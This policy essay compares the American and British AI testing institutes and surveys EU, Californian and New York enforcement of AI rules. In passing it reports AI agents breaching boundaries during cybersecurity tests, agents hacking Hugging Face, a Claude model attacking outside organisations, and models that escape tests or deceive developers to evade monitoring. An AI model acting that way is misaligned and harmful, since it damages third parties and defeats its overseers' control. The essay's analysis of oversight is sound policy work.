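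People learn within a day or two whether the National Weather Service was right about rain. But if CAISI, which tests AI models, warns that a model could help someone build a weapon and the company then fixes the problem, the public sees no disaster and can't tell whether the warning was necessary. Outside experts could judge the evidence, but the agency can't publish all of it without helping people who want to build such a weapon.

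## Supervising frontier models: the American and British testing bodies compared

In November 2023 the American and British governments each announced an institute to test frontier AI models for dangerous abilities. The two have similar jobs and mostly test the same American companies' models. The British institute has several times as much money and publishes its findings, while the American one stopped publishing in June 2026. Because they are otherwise alike, comparing them helps show whether money, staff, legal authority or political choice limits supervision most.

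### What a testing body needs

Testers need access to a model before its release, while the company can still fix it or hold it back. The ordinary interface shows them only what a customer would see, including the model's refusals, so they also need a version without safeguards to learn what the model could do for someone who had bypassed them. Where testing is voluntary, the company decides which version to provide and for how long.

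The testers then give the model tasks that test for skills people could misuse, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and record how far it gets. They also try to get around its safeguards. They report their findings to the company, which fixes the problems it can.

This takes a lot of computing power, because a model may fail at a task many times and then succeed. Suppose that a model can carry out a certain attack in 5 per cent of attempts. The chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is

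0.95^*n*

If a model shows an ability in one of every 20 attempts on average, testers would miss it 60 per cent of the time with 10 attempts and about 5 per cent of the time with 60. Running 500 tasks 60 times each, at an assumed $5 an attempt, would cost $150,000 for one model and $6 million for 40. Companies could reduce this cost by letting testers use their models free, but the testers would then depend on the companies even more.

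Someone also has to design the tasks and judge the results. A model may fail because a task was badly set up or because the model is performing below its real ability. Only experienced people are likely to notice either problem, and AI companies want to hire them too.

Secure facilities matter because an unreleased model is worth stealing and a test can itself do damage. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that AI agents have crossed boundaries during cybersecurity evaluations, so a hacking test needs a network that the model can't leave.

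Finally, a testing body needs freedom to publish. Even if it holds back the most dangerous details, it needs to release enough for outside researchers to check its tests and for customers to choose between models.

### CAISI before 2026

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. The Biden administration put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards, most of them voluntary. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, dropping "safety" from the title.

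Congress gave CAISI $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The small budget therefore dates from the Biden administration, well before the present arguments about the office's independence.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million rather than $10 million, because the office also received a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising technology. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation noted in a letter to Congress that NIST had received $55 million for AI research and measurement, including CAISI's $10 million (ARI, 2026).

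By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 model assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). That month Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it unreleased models, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did. Every major American developer of frontier models was then taking part voluntarily. CAISI's staff included Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on model alignment. Transformer reports that many people consider the staff some of the strongest technical experts in Washington.

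### What happened to CAISI in 2026

In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director of the American testing office. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, took over. In May the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about the new testing agreements without explanation.

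On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. According to a letter from Republican senator Budd (2026) to two White House officials, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency were to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. They would also decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models", and the head of the NSA would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that the order asks companies to voluntarily let the US government see covered models before any other trusted partner does.

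The order made security agencies responsible for the most sensitive testing, and in the same month the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Budd asked that CAISI be allowed to publish again "to the extent possible". He welcomed the NSA's involvement but argued that CAISI's reports helped American researchers and had exposed security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

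The biggest decision of the year in CAISI's field came ten days after the order, when the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models. That led the company to take them offline for everyone. CAISI is part of the department and seems to have tested one of the models a few days earlier, but Transformer found that its work had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a contest among people with access to the president. Neither officials nor companies have any legal duty to listen to CAISI.

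Chris Fall resigned as CAISI director in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department official described the appointment as interim from the start, and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. It had not named one by 8 November, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was still doing both jobs. According to ABC News, members of Congress had begun to ask in August why the public reports had stopped. OpenAI had also urged policymakers to give the office more money and support.

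In the autumn CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report of 12 October that three of its senior officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whom the commerce secretary had invited six months earlier to help manage the office. A White House official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. That explanation is plausible given what happened in June, but the move also brings the testers closer to the people who stopped their reports.

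### Bills to put CAISI into law

No law establishes CAISI, so a president can reorganise or close it without asking Congress. The bill that has made the most progress is H.R. 9363, which the House science committee approved unanimously in June. Roll Call reports that it would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. Its text (House Science Committee, 2026) covers American and foreign AI systems, their security flaws, and help for NIST's laboratories with voluntary standards. CAISI already does much the same work. The bill's main benefit would be stability, which might make recruitment easier.

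Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, thinks CAISI needs about $100 million a year. He offered amendments to authorise that amount and to remove a limit on how many "critical technical experts" the office could hire, but withdrew both, saying that nobody yet knew the right numbers. Transformer explains that House rules also prevented the bill from exceeding the appropriations committee's $20 million ceiling.

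The administration has asked to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update*, a set of slides by two NIST officials (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The $11 million is slightly higher than Congress's figure for the current budget. The extra money would pay for tests of cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, and for studies of Chinese models. CAISI began that fiscal year without knowing whether it would get the increase.

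Two other proposals go further. Obernolte and a Democrat, Lori Trahan, drafted a broad AI bill that would authorise $100 million, move CAISI out of NIST and have it license private auditors. The draft lost most of its Democratic support because it would also have overridden many state AI laws. In July Senator Mark Warner proposed a bill on testing frontier models before public release (U.S. Senate, 2026). The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

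### UK AISI

UK AISI, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), grew out of a task force that the British government set up in 2023 with £100 million. In its research spending plans, DSIT (2025) lists £66 million for the institute in 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, a cut of 9 per cent followed by a freeze. If prices rise by 2 per cent a year, the £60 million for 2029/30 will buy what about £55 million bought in 2025/26. DSIT describes the money as enough "to maintain current operations", although there will be more models and they will be harder to test.

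By July 2026 the institute had over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to DSIT (2026). Evaluators elsewhere now use Inspect, the free testing software it wrote. AISI puts its research grants, which fund work outside the institute, at more than £15 million.

The British government has treated publishing test results as part of the AI Security Institute's work. In December 2025 the institute released a summary of two years of tests, and the government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025) gave transparency and public understanding as reasons for publishing it.

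| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Money in 2026 | $10 million from Congress, about $15 million with the loan | £60 million, or about $80 million |
| Future money | $28 million requested for fiscal 2027 | £60 million a year until 2029/30 |
| Staff | Less than a third as many as UK AISI | Over 100 technical staff |
| Tests | More than 40 assessments by May 2026 | More than 30 models by July 2026 |
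| Power to compel access | None | None |
| Public reports | None since June 2026 | Yes |
| Leadership in November 2026 | An acting director with another job | Two directors |

ABC News gives a ratio of eight to one, comparing Britain's $80 million with America's $10 million. Transformer includes the loan and gets almost six to one. Both ratios somewhat exaggerate the difference in testing, because part of the British money goes to grants and the American security agencies do tests that CAISI's budget doesn't cover.

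The number of tests is a poor measure of their quality. An assessment may take a day or a month, and CAISI's total includes Chinese models that anyone can download. The documents that companies publish with new models are better evidence. Transformer notes that the documents from OpenAI for GPT-5.6 and from Anthropic for Mythos and Fable list several flaws found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. Companies choose what to include, and some American findings may be secret, but the difference suggests that the British testers were finding more, or at least that their findings were reaching the public.

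### Money

Fiscal capacity explains almost none of the funding gap between CAISI and UK AISI. Britain, whose budget is also tight, spends about 0.002 per cent of GDP on UK AISI, and the same share of American GDP would be roughly $640 million. CAISI doesn't need that much, because testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one.

For fiscal 2026 the president proposed cutting NIST's budget to $832 million, but Congress gave it $1,847 million. The table shows where Congress chose to put the money, in millions of dollars. It combines the June figures with a breakdown of the total from an earlier set of slides by Gates and Szakal, presented in March. "Directed projects" are research and building projects outside NIST that members of Congress chose themselves.

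| | NIST laboratories | Directed projects | NIST total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, enacted | 857.2 | 303.0 | 1,460.0 |
| 2025, enacted | 857.2 | 0 | 1,157.0 |
| 2026, president's request | 707.2 | 0 | 831.9 |
| 2026, enacted | 843.9 | 663.2 | 1,847.1 |
| 2027, president's request | 729.2 | 0 | 854.0 |
| 2027, House version | 725.4 | 274.6 | 1,299.8 |

NIST's total funding rose by $690 million between 2025 and 2026. Projects directed by Congress account for 96 per cent of the increase, while funding for the laboratories fell by $13 million. The comparison with 2025 is a little unfair to Congress, since there were no directed projects that year, but funding for these projects also more than doubled between 2024 and 2026, while laboratory funding fell. In 2026 directed projects received 66 times as much as CAISI.

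Congress protected NIST from the president's cuts but did nothing for CAISI, its AI testing office. Members don't necessarily dislike CAISI, but it has very few supporters in any district, whereas a new university building has them in the district where it is built. Opponents of the Superconducting Super Collider found it easy to cancel for a similar reason.

The president's request for 2027 does the opposite, giving CAISI $17 million more but NIST's laboratories as a whole $115 million less. CAISI might therefore lose colleagues whose help it needs with measurement or cybersecurity.

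Budget procedure also makes some difference. British ministers could set out the institute's budget for four years in a single plan, and they can normally rely on a majority in Parliament to approve it. An American president who wants to nearly triple CAISI's budget has to wait for Congress's yearly spending bill.

### Pay and job cuts

Kratsios told the House science committee in July that people who can test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector, and that CAISI needed money to bring them in for "tours of duty". The general federal pay scale stops at $197,200 in 2026, although special arrangements allow somewhat more. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards alone averaged about $1.5 million per employee, more than seven times the top of that scale.

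British pay is no better. UK AISI has advertised technical jobs at about £65,000 to £145,000 (roughly $193,000 at the top). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, still judge that the institute has been effective at bringing leading technical people into government. It grew from nothing to more than 100 technical staff in under three years. This is some of the best evidence that a government can recruit AI specialists without matching company pay, if it offers interesting work and enough colleagues to do it with. London may be an easier place to recruit than Washington or San Francisco, because it has fewer frontier companies competing for staff.

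CAISI could not have grown in the same way on $10 million, whatever salaries it offered. If each specialist costs $250,000 a year including overheads, the whole budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. A larger budget would also help CAISI raise pay. Giving 50 specialists an extra $300,000 each would cost $15 million, less than the increase the administration has requested, but Congress would have to allow such salaries.

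Job security is harder to compare. The head of the federal personnel office said in November 2025 that about 317,000 people would leave the government that year and 68,000 would join it, a net loss of about a tenth of the civilian workforce. Technical teams lost people early. In March 2025 the government closed 18F, a group of about 90 software specialists who helped agencies build websites and other services, and NIST dismissed about 73 employees in their trial period. New employees are the easiest to dismiss, so such cuts fall hardest on recent recruits. The Biden administration had hired more than 200 AI specialists by mid-2024. By December 2025 the government was trying to hire technical people again, and it announced a scheme for about 1,000 of them to serve for two years.

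It is unclear how many of these losses were at CAISI itself. The cuts can't explain its budget, which was $10 million before they began. The cuts and the removal of a director after four days probably make recruitment harder.

Burns's removal is also the clearest evidence that CAISI's problem in April was not a lack of qualified candidates, since the Commerce Department had found an AI researcher from a leading company who was willing to take the job. The long vacancy since July is harder to explain. The department may be unable to find anyone suitable, or suitable people may have been deterred by what happened to the last two directors.

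### Political choice and independence

Money and staff together could explain most of the difference in how much testing the two bodies do. They don't explain the end of CAISI's reports, which would cost almost nothing to resume, or its weak influence in June. CAISI could use $100 million from Congress to buy computing power and gradually hire more people, but the administration would still decide whether anyone outside government saw the results.

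The administration has some good reasons for secrecy. A detailed report on a model's hacking ability might help attackers, and the NSA knows far more about cyberattacks than NIST does. These are reasons to withhold particular findings, but they don't explain why CAISI should publish nothing, not even general comparisons like the ones it used to make between Chinese and American models.

The administration has asked Congress for more money for its testing office, so it seems to want good testing, but it also seems to want to control the results. That control would suit the White House Accord, its voluntary agreement with the companies, because independent reports might show that a company was breaking its promises.

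UK AISI publishes more, but it has no legal independence either. It is part of a government department, and a minister could stop its reports much as the Trump administration stopped CAISI's. It is also close to the prime minister. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises him on AI, and its directors can address him publicly, as de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) did in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. According to Transformer, the institute has more influence across government than CAISI and works with agencies such as the National Cyber Security Centre.

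Britain's experience partly supports people who want CAISI nearer the White House. Access to the prime minister has accompanied influence there and has not prevented publication. But continued publication depends on ministers wanting the findings to be public. A law requiring CAISI to publish each assessment, with dangerous details removed, would protect publication better than moving CAISI closer to the White House.

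The British institute's independence from companies is open to question. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announces £5.6 million from OpenAI for a research fund led by UK AISI, about a fifth of the £27 million available. The fund supports research into making AI systems behave as intended and doesn't pay for tests of OpenAI's models. But the institute relies on OpenAI's goodwill for access to its models, and now also for part of the funding of a flagship programme, which gives its managers two reasons to avoid a quarrel with the company.

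### Legal authority

Neither body has the legal authority to force a company to hand over a model, which limits both but doesn't explain why one does better than the other. The problem became obvious in Britain in 2026, when the American government intervened. Citing press reports, Butcher (2026) wrote in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* on 11 October that the White House had reversed a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models. The next day, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that UK AISI was now evaluating the latest generation, after work with the developers and the US government. For a time, an institute with more than 100 technical staff and a secure budget could not do an important part of its job because another country had withdrawn its permission.

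Pressure for a British law has grown since the summer. In July the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, called for a regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when it found harm. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarises the institute's criticism that UK AISI has excellent technical skills but no connection to enforcement. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing in August without ruling out a law. By October he was promising to legislate "wherever necessary". In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed gaps in British policy, including the lack of legal powers over access and of a power to stop dangerous systems.

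Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would give companies a strong reason to cooperate, but it couldn't overrule American law. The University of Surrey notes that under the American restrictions in June, Anthropic needed a licence to give foreigners access to its two most capable models, even outside the United States. That rule would have covered a British official testing models in London. If British law demanded access and American law forbade it, a Californian company would probably obey American law and keep the model out of Britain.

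Congress could give CAISI the same power over American companies without creating this conflict. The companies already allow the tests, so a legal duty would burden them little at first. It would matter when a company wanted to release a model quickly and the testers asked for more time.

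## Enforcing AI laws with small staffs in Europe and the United States

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to a frontier model for testing and fine a company that refuses. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI has this power. But the Commission has far fewer people than UK AISI to do the testing. California and New York have chosen laws that need few testers because they mostly require companies to publish and report information.

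### What each step of enforcement demands

To enforce a law on AI, an authority has to learn that a company may have broken it, obtain evidence, judge whether the evidence shows a breach, impose a penalty and defend that penalty in court. One weak step can make most cases fail. Suppose an authority succeeds 95 per cent of the time at four of these steps but judges the evidence correctly only 30 per cent of the time. If the steps are independent, it will complete all five for about 24 per cent of breaches (0.95⁴ × 0.3), and larger fines won't raise that figure.

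The EU's first case shows what the steps involve. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic said that a Claude model had attacked three outside organisations during testing. **Learning** of these incidents took no effort because the companies announced them. To learn of breaches that companies don't disclose, the Commission has opened confidential channels for complaints, whistleblowers and businesses that build on other firms' models, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These channels are cheap to run, but someone has to pick out the serious reports.

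**Obtaining evidence** depends mainly on legal authority. EU officials found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent formal requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). More than four months after the Hugging Face hack, it was still assessing the replies and preparing formal investigations that could open in December or January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

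**Judging the evidence** takes both lawyers and engineers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) discusses whether the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, covers models that escape from a test. The Act exempts research and testing before release, and both incidents happened during tests. The Commission can argue that Article 55 makes developers of the most capable models assess risks from a model's "development" as well as from its use. If the courts accept that, officials still have to show what a careful developer would have done to contain the agents, which is much easier for someone who has run such tests.

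Imposing a penalty takes little expertise but some political courage. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a law other than the AI Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

**Surviving an appeal** depends on how well officials did the earlier work. In 2009 the Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion for unfair rebates. Intel fought the decision for fifteen years, and in 2024 the EU's highest court upheld a ruling that annulled the fine because the Commission's economic analysis was flawed. AI companies can afford the same kind of defence, and the science of testing models is much less settled than the economics of rebates.

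### The European AI Office

The Commission's AI Office enforces the Act against providers of general-purpose models. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal from the EU market.

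All providers must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also deal with the risk of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks or loss of control. Most follow a voluntary code of practice that sets out how to comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, but Meta did not.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, only three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to providers of general-purpose models, with extra questions for providers of the most advanced ones.

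Published staff figures for the EU AI Office differ slightly. A Commission official told Soares that it had 145 people in six teams, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36 in the evaluation unit. By either count, the office has well under half as many people working on AI safety as UK AISI has technical staff. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all 38 went to the safety and compliance teams, those teams would have 110 people in total. The Swiss organisation Pour Demain recommends at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

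The office's budget is harder to establish, so the staff numbers are a better guide to what it can do. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gives a budget of €46.5 million, less than half of what UK AISI started with, and adds that at least two of the office's staff had left for the British institute. The think tank Chatham House writes that the EU allocated €1 billion to enforcing and implementing the AI Act, but that is more than twenty times as much and must cover far more than the office.

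The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and a panel of 60 scientists advises it and can warn it about particular models. Outside experts can't do the whole job, because officials still have to choose what to test and decide what the results mean. The Commission can also use other EU laws. In January 2026 it opened an investigation of X's Grok tool under the Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

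The office is weakest at checking what companies tell it. In an open letter that Uuk describes, several organisations and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, point out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing use and test results. The office has the legal power to do this for any provider, but it probably has enough staff to do it thoroughly for only a few. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI, who says about 35 people work on enforcement, told Soares that they should concentrate on the developers of the most capable models. That is sensible, because only a handful of companies train such models.

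### National authorities and postponed rules

The AI Office shares enforcement of the Act with national authorities, which supervise most AI systems built for particular uses, such as choosing job applicants or assessing loans. Each of the 27 member states had until 2 August 2025 to name at least one market surveillance authority, which investigates products on sale, and one notifying authority, which approves the organisations that certify them.

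Most EU states were late in naming the authorities that enforce the AI Act. The study *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found the majority behind schedule one week before the deadline. In March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had eight entries, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). On 17 June, more than ten months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, counted nine states that had named both kinds of authority, 12 that had made some progress and six that had named neither. In August the Danish newspaper B.T. reported in *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) that Denmark still had no national supervisor, so people there had nowhere to send complaints.

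These counts don't measure how many authorities have enough staff. A government can meet its legal duty by giving the job to an existing agency where nobody understands AI, so probably fewer states are ready to enforce the Act than have named an authority.

Meanwhile the EU postponed some of the rules these authorities were supposed to enforce. The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and the version that became law delayed the rules for "high-risk" systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. The rules for general-purpose models and the Commission's power to enforce them stayed on schedule.

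### Lack of capacity or worry about competitiveness

The official reason for the postponement was a shortage of capacity, mostly outside government. Companies can show that they comply with the high-risk rules by following technical standards, which the European standards bodies had not finished writing. Lawfare reports that the original proposal tied the delay to the readiness of the standards and of the system for assessing products. These gaps alone made some delay reasonable, since companies would otherwise have had to guess what the rules required.

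However, the final law uses fixed dates, so the rules will not start early even if the standards are ready. Fixed dates make planning easier, but they also suggest that politicians wanted the delay for its own sake. Chatham House attributes the EU's change of direction to pressure from industry, fear of an American backlash and anxiety about growth. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in September the New York Times blamed the Act's slow start on both competitiveness and shortages of staff and money.

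Politicians' worries about European competitiveness or a lack of standards could each explain which rules were postponed. The postponed rules apply to thousands of European businesses, while those that went ahead apply mostly to American companies. The postponed rules also lacked standards, while the rules for general-purpose AI already had a code of practice. A small staff was not enough to cause a delay, since the AI Office's powers took effect on time even though the office was short of people.

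Naming an existing agency as a national authority costs a government almost nothing, and a shortage of specialists doesn't prevent it. Six governments have still named no authority after ten months, most likely because they don't consider it urgent. The Commission could have put pressure on them. Its *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* warns that a state that misses the deadline risks a formal infringement procedure. The amendments also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. National authorities will have to enforce much of that ban, so politicians were willing to give them more work when they wanted the result.

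The AI Office's staff shortage is also largely a choice. If each of the 38 proposed posts costs €150,000 a year, the total would be €5.7 million, out of an annual EU budget of about €190 billion. The EU can clearly afford the posts, though hiring may still be slow.

Missing standards probably explain why the high-risk rules could not start in August 2026. Worry about competitiveness better explains why the delay is as long as 16 months and why governments did so little to prepare for the original date.

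### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, publish a transparency report when they release a new model, and regularly send a summary of catastrophic risks from using their models internally to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which is better known for dealing with earthquakes and wildfires. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in immediate danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can sue companies that break the law.

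New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The earlier version would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law omits that ban, which would have required the state to judge models. AI companies will send reports to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, and will fund the office through charges.

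| | EU AI Act, general-purpose models | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Main duties | Documentation, and risk assessment for the most advanced models | Safety framework, transparency reports, summaries of internal risks | Safety framework, much as in California |
| Time to report an incident | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours |
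| Who receives reports | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Staff | 38 in AI safety, 34 in compliance | No number set by the law | No number set by the law |
| Power to test a model | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

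The state penalties are very small for companies of this size. For a company with yearly sales of $30 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $900 million, or 11 days of sales. California's maximum fine for one violation would equal about 18 minutes of sales. The state fines alone will not persuade such a company to delay a profitable model, but it might still obey to avoid a public lawsuit, or because customers and other regulators read the same documents.

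The states may also have to defend their AI laws in court. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws. A disclosure law is easier to defend than a refusal to let a company sell its product, though companies can argue that forced disclosure violates their right to free speech.

### Why disclosure needs fewer officials than licensing

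Suppose companies submit 40 models a year for a licence, and each model takes six specialists six weeks to examine. That is 1,440 weeks of work, or 32 full-time specialists if each works 45 weeks a year, which would take up most of the AI Office's safety team. If the law only requires a report on each model, and each report takes a week to read, one official could read them all.

If a licensing office falls behind, companies lose money while they wait, and officials come under pressure to approve models they haven't properly examined. If a disclosure office falls behind, its staff leave reports unread for a while, but companies don't have to wait for them. Journalists, researchers, rival companies and insurers can read the published reports at no cost to the state, and employees who know that a report is false can tell the authorities.

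Disclosure laws save regulators work by leaving the important judgements to companies, so they miss several kinds of danger. SB 53 lets a developer write its own safety framework and penalises the developer for not following it, so a company that promises little is less likely to break the law than one that promises a lot. A company also can't report a dangerous ability it never tested for. If it did test and described the results too favourably, the state would have to prove the description was misleading without any right to test the model itself.

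SB 53's definitions leave further gaps. Loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face hack injured nobody and began in a safety exercise, so OpenAI could have argued that it had no duty to report it in California. Developers with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt from most of the law, however capable their models are.

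Disclosure is still useful despite these gaps. Outsiders can hold a company to its published framework, and an incident report may prompt other developers to fix the same flaw. A state with too few specialists to enforce a licensing law is better off with a disclosure law that it can enforce. However, disclosure laws work best on companies that are careless but basically honest.

### Powers that cost little to use

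The US government has stronger ways to put pressure on AI companies, and most require only an official's signature and some lawyers.

Procurement terms are conditions that the government sets as a customer. They can require suppliers to pass security checks or disclose test results, and they don't need a new law. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. But a company that earns most of its money elsewhere can refuse the terms, as Anthropic did.

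Export controls are harder to escape. In June 2026, Anthropic took two models offline because of them. The Commerce Department already had the legal authority and did not first have to show a court that the models were dangerous. But the controls are crude, since they were designed to keep technology from foreigners and American customers lost access too.

More unusually, the Pentagon designated Anthropic, an American company, as a supply-chain risk in a contract dispute. Congress created this power mainly to keep out suppliers that a foreign adversary might use to sabotage or spy on military systems. A designation can keep a company's products out of defence contracts, including the work of other contractors.

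The courts have so far disagreed about whether this was lawful, partly because the government relied on two different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November, when the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer described it in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

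The reasoning in the appeals ruling might apply to any AI supplier that the government has a dispute with, because nearly every AI company can alter its models through updates. The government may also need less technical evidence to defend its use of national security powers on appeal than to defend an ordinary fine, because judges are reluctant to second-guess the military. This makes national security powers attractive to a government with few experts, and easier to misuse.

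### Why coercion is not judgement

None of these powers helps officials find out whether a model is safe. The Pentagon didn't need to test Claude to designate its maker, and CAISI's tests had little influence on the export restrictions.

This also limits how well penalties work. Let *F* be the penalty, *q*₁ the chance that a careless company suffers it and *q*₀ the chance that a careful one does. By being careful, a company can expect to save

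(*q*₁ − *q*₀) × *F*

If officials can't tell careful companies from careless ones, both are equally likely to be penalized, so being careful saves a company nothing in expected penalties, however large the penalty. Suppose the penalty, *F*, is $900 million, and good testing raises the chance of penalizing a careless company, *q*₁, to 30 per cent and lowers the chance of penalizing a careful one, *q*₀, to 2 per cent. Being careful then saves a company $252 million in expected penalties, even though the penalty itself hasn't changed.

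If companies see that punishment follows quarrels with officials rather than safety failures, they have good reason to spend on lobbying and to avoid criticising the government, but no additional reason to test their models better.

Coercion is still useful in an emergency. If a model is already attacking hospitals, officials can tell without a long evaluation that someone should switch it off. They need judgement for the more common case, in which a model has done no visible harm and its developer says it is safe.

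### What poorer states can do

Most countries have neither the AI Office's staff nor Washington's hold over the companies. The widest recent comparison is by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. They assessed how prepared 24 countries were on 31 August 2026 to deal with the risks of frontier AI, in six areas:

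- laws, institutions and standards
- technical safety research and evaluation
- checking that companies comply
- monitoring risks and responding to incidents
- deciding who is responsible when something goes wrong, including for AI agents and open models
- international cooperation and training.

The researchers built the 22 indicators in the six areas from 130 yes-or-no questions about public evidence. For example, they ask whether a country has a legal duty to report AI incidents and whether a regulator has acted on one. The answers place the country in one of five tiers on each indicator. On laws, a national strategy and a set of ethical principles earn the second-lowest tier, a binding rule earns the middle tier, and a rule that a regulator has acted on can earn the second-highest. The researchers don't add the tiers into a total score or rank the countries.

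The countries did best at the work that needs the fewest specialists. About two thirds had what Qiao and colleagues call relatively stable arrangements for setting standards. Fewer than 40 per cent had them for adversarial testing, about a quarter for reporting incidents, and about a fifth for controlling how companies deploy AI. Qiao and colleagues say progress in safety research and testing is uneven because this work depends on specialist teams, accumulated tools and steady investment.

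The 13 high-income countries were much better prepared than the rest. The eight upper-middle-income countries and the three poorer ones were similarly prepared overall, although the poorer group was weaker in technical evaluation and in assigning responsibility.

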